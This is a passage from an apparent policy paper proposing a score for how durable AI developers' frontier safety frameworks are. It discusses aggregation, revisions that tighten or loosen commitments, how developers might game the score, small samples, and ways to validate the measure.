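The three parts overlap somewhat, because procedure and revision record both concern formal change. The procedure is like a central bank governor's legal term, and the record is like the governor's actual time in office. If the procedure looks demanding but the company keeps loosening its rules, the record is the better guide, and an assessment based on the weakest part reflects that. If the procedure is easy but the company has loosened nothing, it may have had no reason to. The low procedural score is then a sensible warning, although it would be too harsh on a company with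 strong unwritten norms, like those that restrain Britain's Parliament.

Taking the lowest score also lets measurement errors pull the assessment down. If B's three true scores are all 0.6 and the coder's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest measured score will average about 0.52. The effect is largest for frameworks whose three scores are similar.

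Any single number also fails to show which parts need fixing. A framework that scored 0.2 on every part would tie with A. But A's developer could improve greatly just by publishing its interpretations and sticking to them, while the other developer would have to change almost everything. Raters should publish all three scores with their ranges and use the lowest score alone only when they need a ranking.

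### Policies that promise little

A developer that promises only to "consider" serious risks will never need to loosen its framework. It could score 1 for revision and, because its rules never require it to act against its interests, would have no occasions to count against it for reinterpretation. A rater must therefore score the framework's content separately and show that score beside its rigidity. The existing ratings of content could supply that score.

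Multiplying the two scores would have the same problem as averaging. A framework that scores 0.9 for content and 0.2 for rigidity would get 0.18, as would one that scores 0.2 for content and 0.9 for rigidity. The first makes demanding promises that its developer can easily drop, while the second makes modest promises that outsiders can rely on. Investors and regulators may reasonably treat the two differently.

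Raters could also apply the measure to a fixed list of commitments, such as testing before release, halting when safeguards are inadequate, and protecting models from theft. If a developer has not made one of these commitments, raters would enter "none" so that readers don't mistake a missing commitment for a durable one.

### Revisions that tighten the rules

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, published in April 2026, made ten commitments stricter, loosened six and added eleven. A revision rate would count it the same way as Anthropic's version 3.0. The measure proposed here treats a tightened commitment as kept, so DeepMind's version scores 0.85 and Anthropic's scores 0.19.

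Tightening one commitment doesn't cancel out loosening another. Changes that loosen and tighten the same commitment are harder to classify. Zhu counts them as loosening, but without them the overall share of loosening changes falls only from 75 to 70 percent.

The procedural questions also concern only loosening, so a company loses no points by letting stricter rules take effect at once.

### Writing for the score

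Once a score matters to investors or regulators, developers have a reason to write their frameworks to suit it. Bebchuk and colleagues saw the same risk in the ratings sold by firms that advise shareholders. One rating had 61 elements and another more than 600, and companies were under pressure to improve their rankings. They could do this with irrelevant changes, then use the better ranking to avoid the few changes that mattered. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise raises the possibility that public scoring encourages developers to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

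The procedural score would be the easiest to manipulate. A developer could promise to wait six months before loosening its framework but exempt "clarifications", and then call most changes clarifications. A developer could also inflate the revision score by splitting commitments into smaller ones. If a framework has ten equally weighted commitments, dropping one reduces the score to 0.90. If the developer first splits the other nine into 99, dropping the same commitment reduces it only to 0.99. A fixed list of commitments would prevent this.

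Ranking frameworks by their weakest part also helps, because a company can't raise its ranking by improving the parts where it already does well. Some drafting to score well would be welcome. If a developer wanted a higher score and so gave an independent body a real veto over loosening its framework, outsiders would have more reason to rely on that framework.

### Few developers and short records

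Only seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had published more than one labelled version by July 2026. To be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, a rank correlation between companies' scores and their later behaviour would have to reach about 0.79 with seven companies or about 0.59 with all twelve, so a useful measure could fail the test with either sample size.

Counting commitments instead of companies overstates the amount of independent evidence. Anthropic's directors loosened 56 commitments by approving version 3.0, which is much closer to one decision than to 56 independent ones. There are also too few companies to estimate the weights statistically, which researchers can do with dozens of countries. Raters have to choose the weights by judgment and show how the results change under other choices.

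### Testing the measure

The most convincing test would be to publish scores now and compare them with what developers do later. Raters would also have to define competitive pressure in advance, for example as a rival releasing a clearly stronger model or a company's own model reaching a threshold that requires costly safeguards. After such an event, coders who hadn't seen the scores would compare the old and new texts. If the measure works, developers with low scores should loosen more of their commitments than those with high scores under similar pressure. OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, so an early test could begin by scoring version 2 before the new text appears.

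A fair test of the combined measure uses only loosening that happens after the scoring date, because the revision score already includes earlier loosening and testing against it would be circular. The combined measure should also predict later changes better than its simplest part alone, as the combined central bank index predicted inflation somewhat better than the legal score did.

Researchers could get results sooner by scoring old frameworks and checking what happened next, but human coders may remember the outcome. A language model trained before February 2026 could score Anthropic's version 2.2 without any information about version 3.0. Models seem able to do part of this work. In Zhu's study, two Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments, and their agreement with his codes on whether each had become stronger or weaker was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But no person other than Zhu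 coded the texts independently, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Other human coders and models from other companies should repeat the exercise.

Even a good prediction wouldn't show that hard procedures cause developers to keep their promises. Companies that already intend to keep them may be the most willing to accept a strict change clause, while companies that expect heavy pressure may adopt one to reassure the public. Studies of takeover defences had a similar problem, and solved it by finding reasons for adopting a defence that were unrelated to the risk of a bid.

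A new law could provide such a reason for AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In revisions before then, 78 percent of material changes loosened existing commitments, compared with 72 percent afterwards. The difference is small, the revisions are few, and the law only requires developers to publish and justify their changes. If a government required a waiting period before any loosening, researchers could compare the developers it covered with those it didn't, before and after the requirement took effect.
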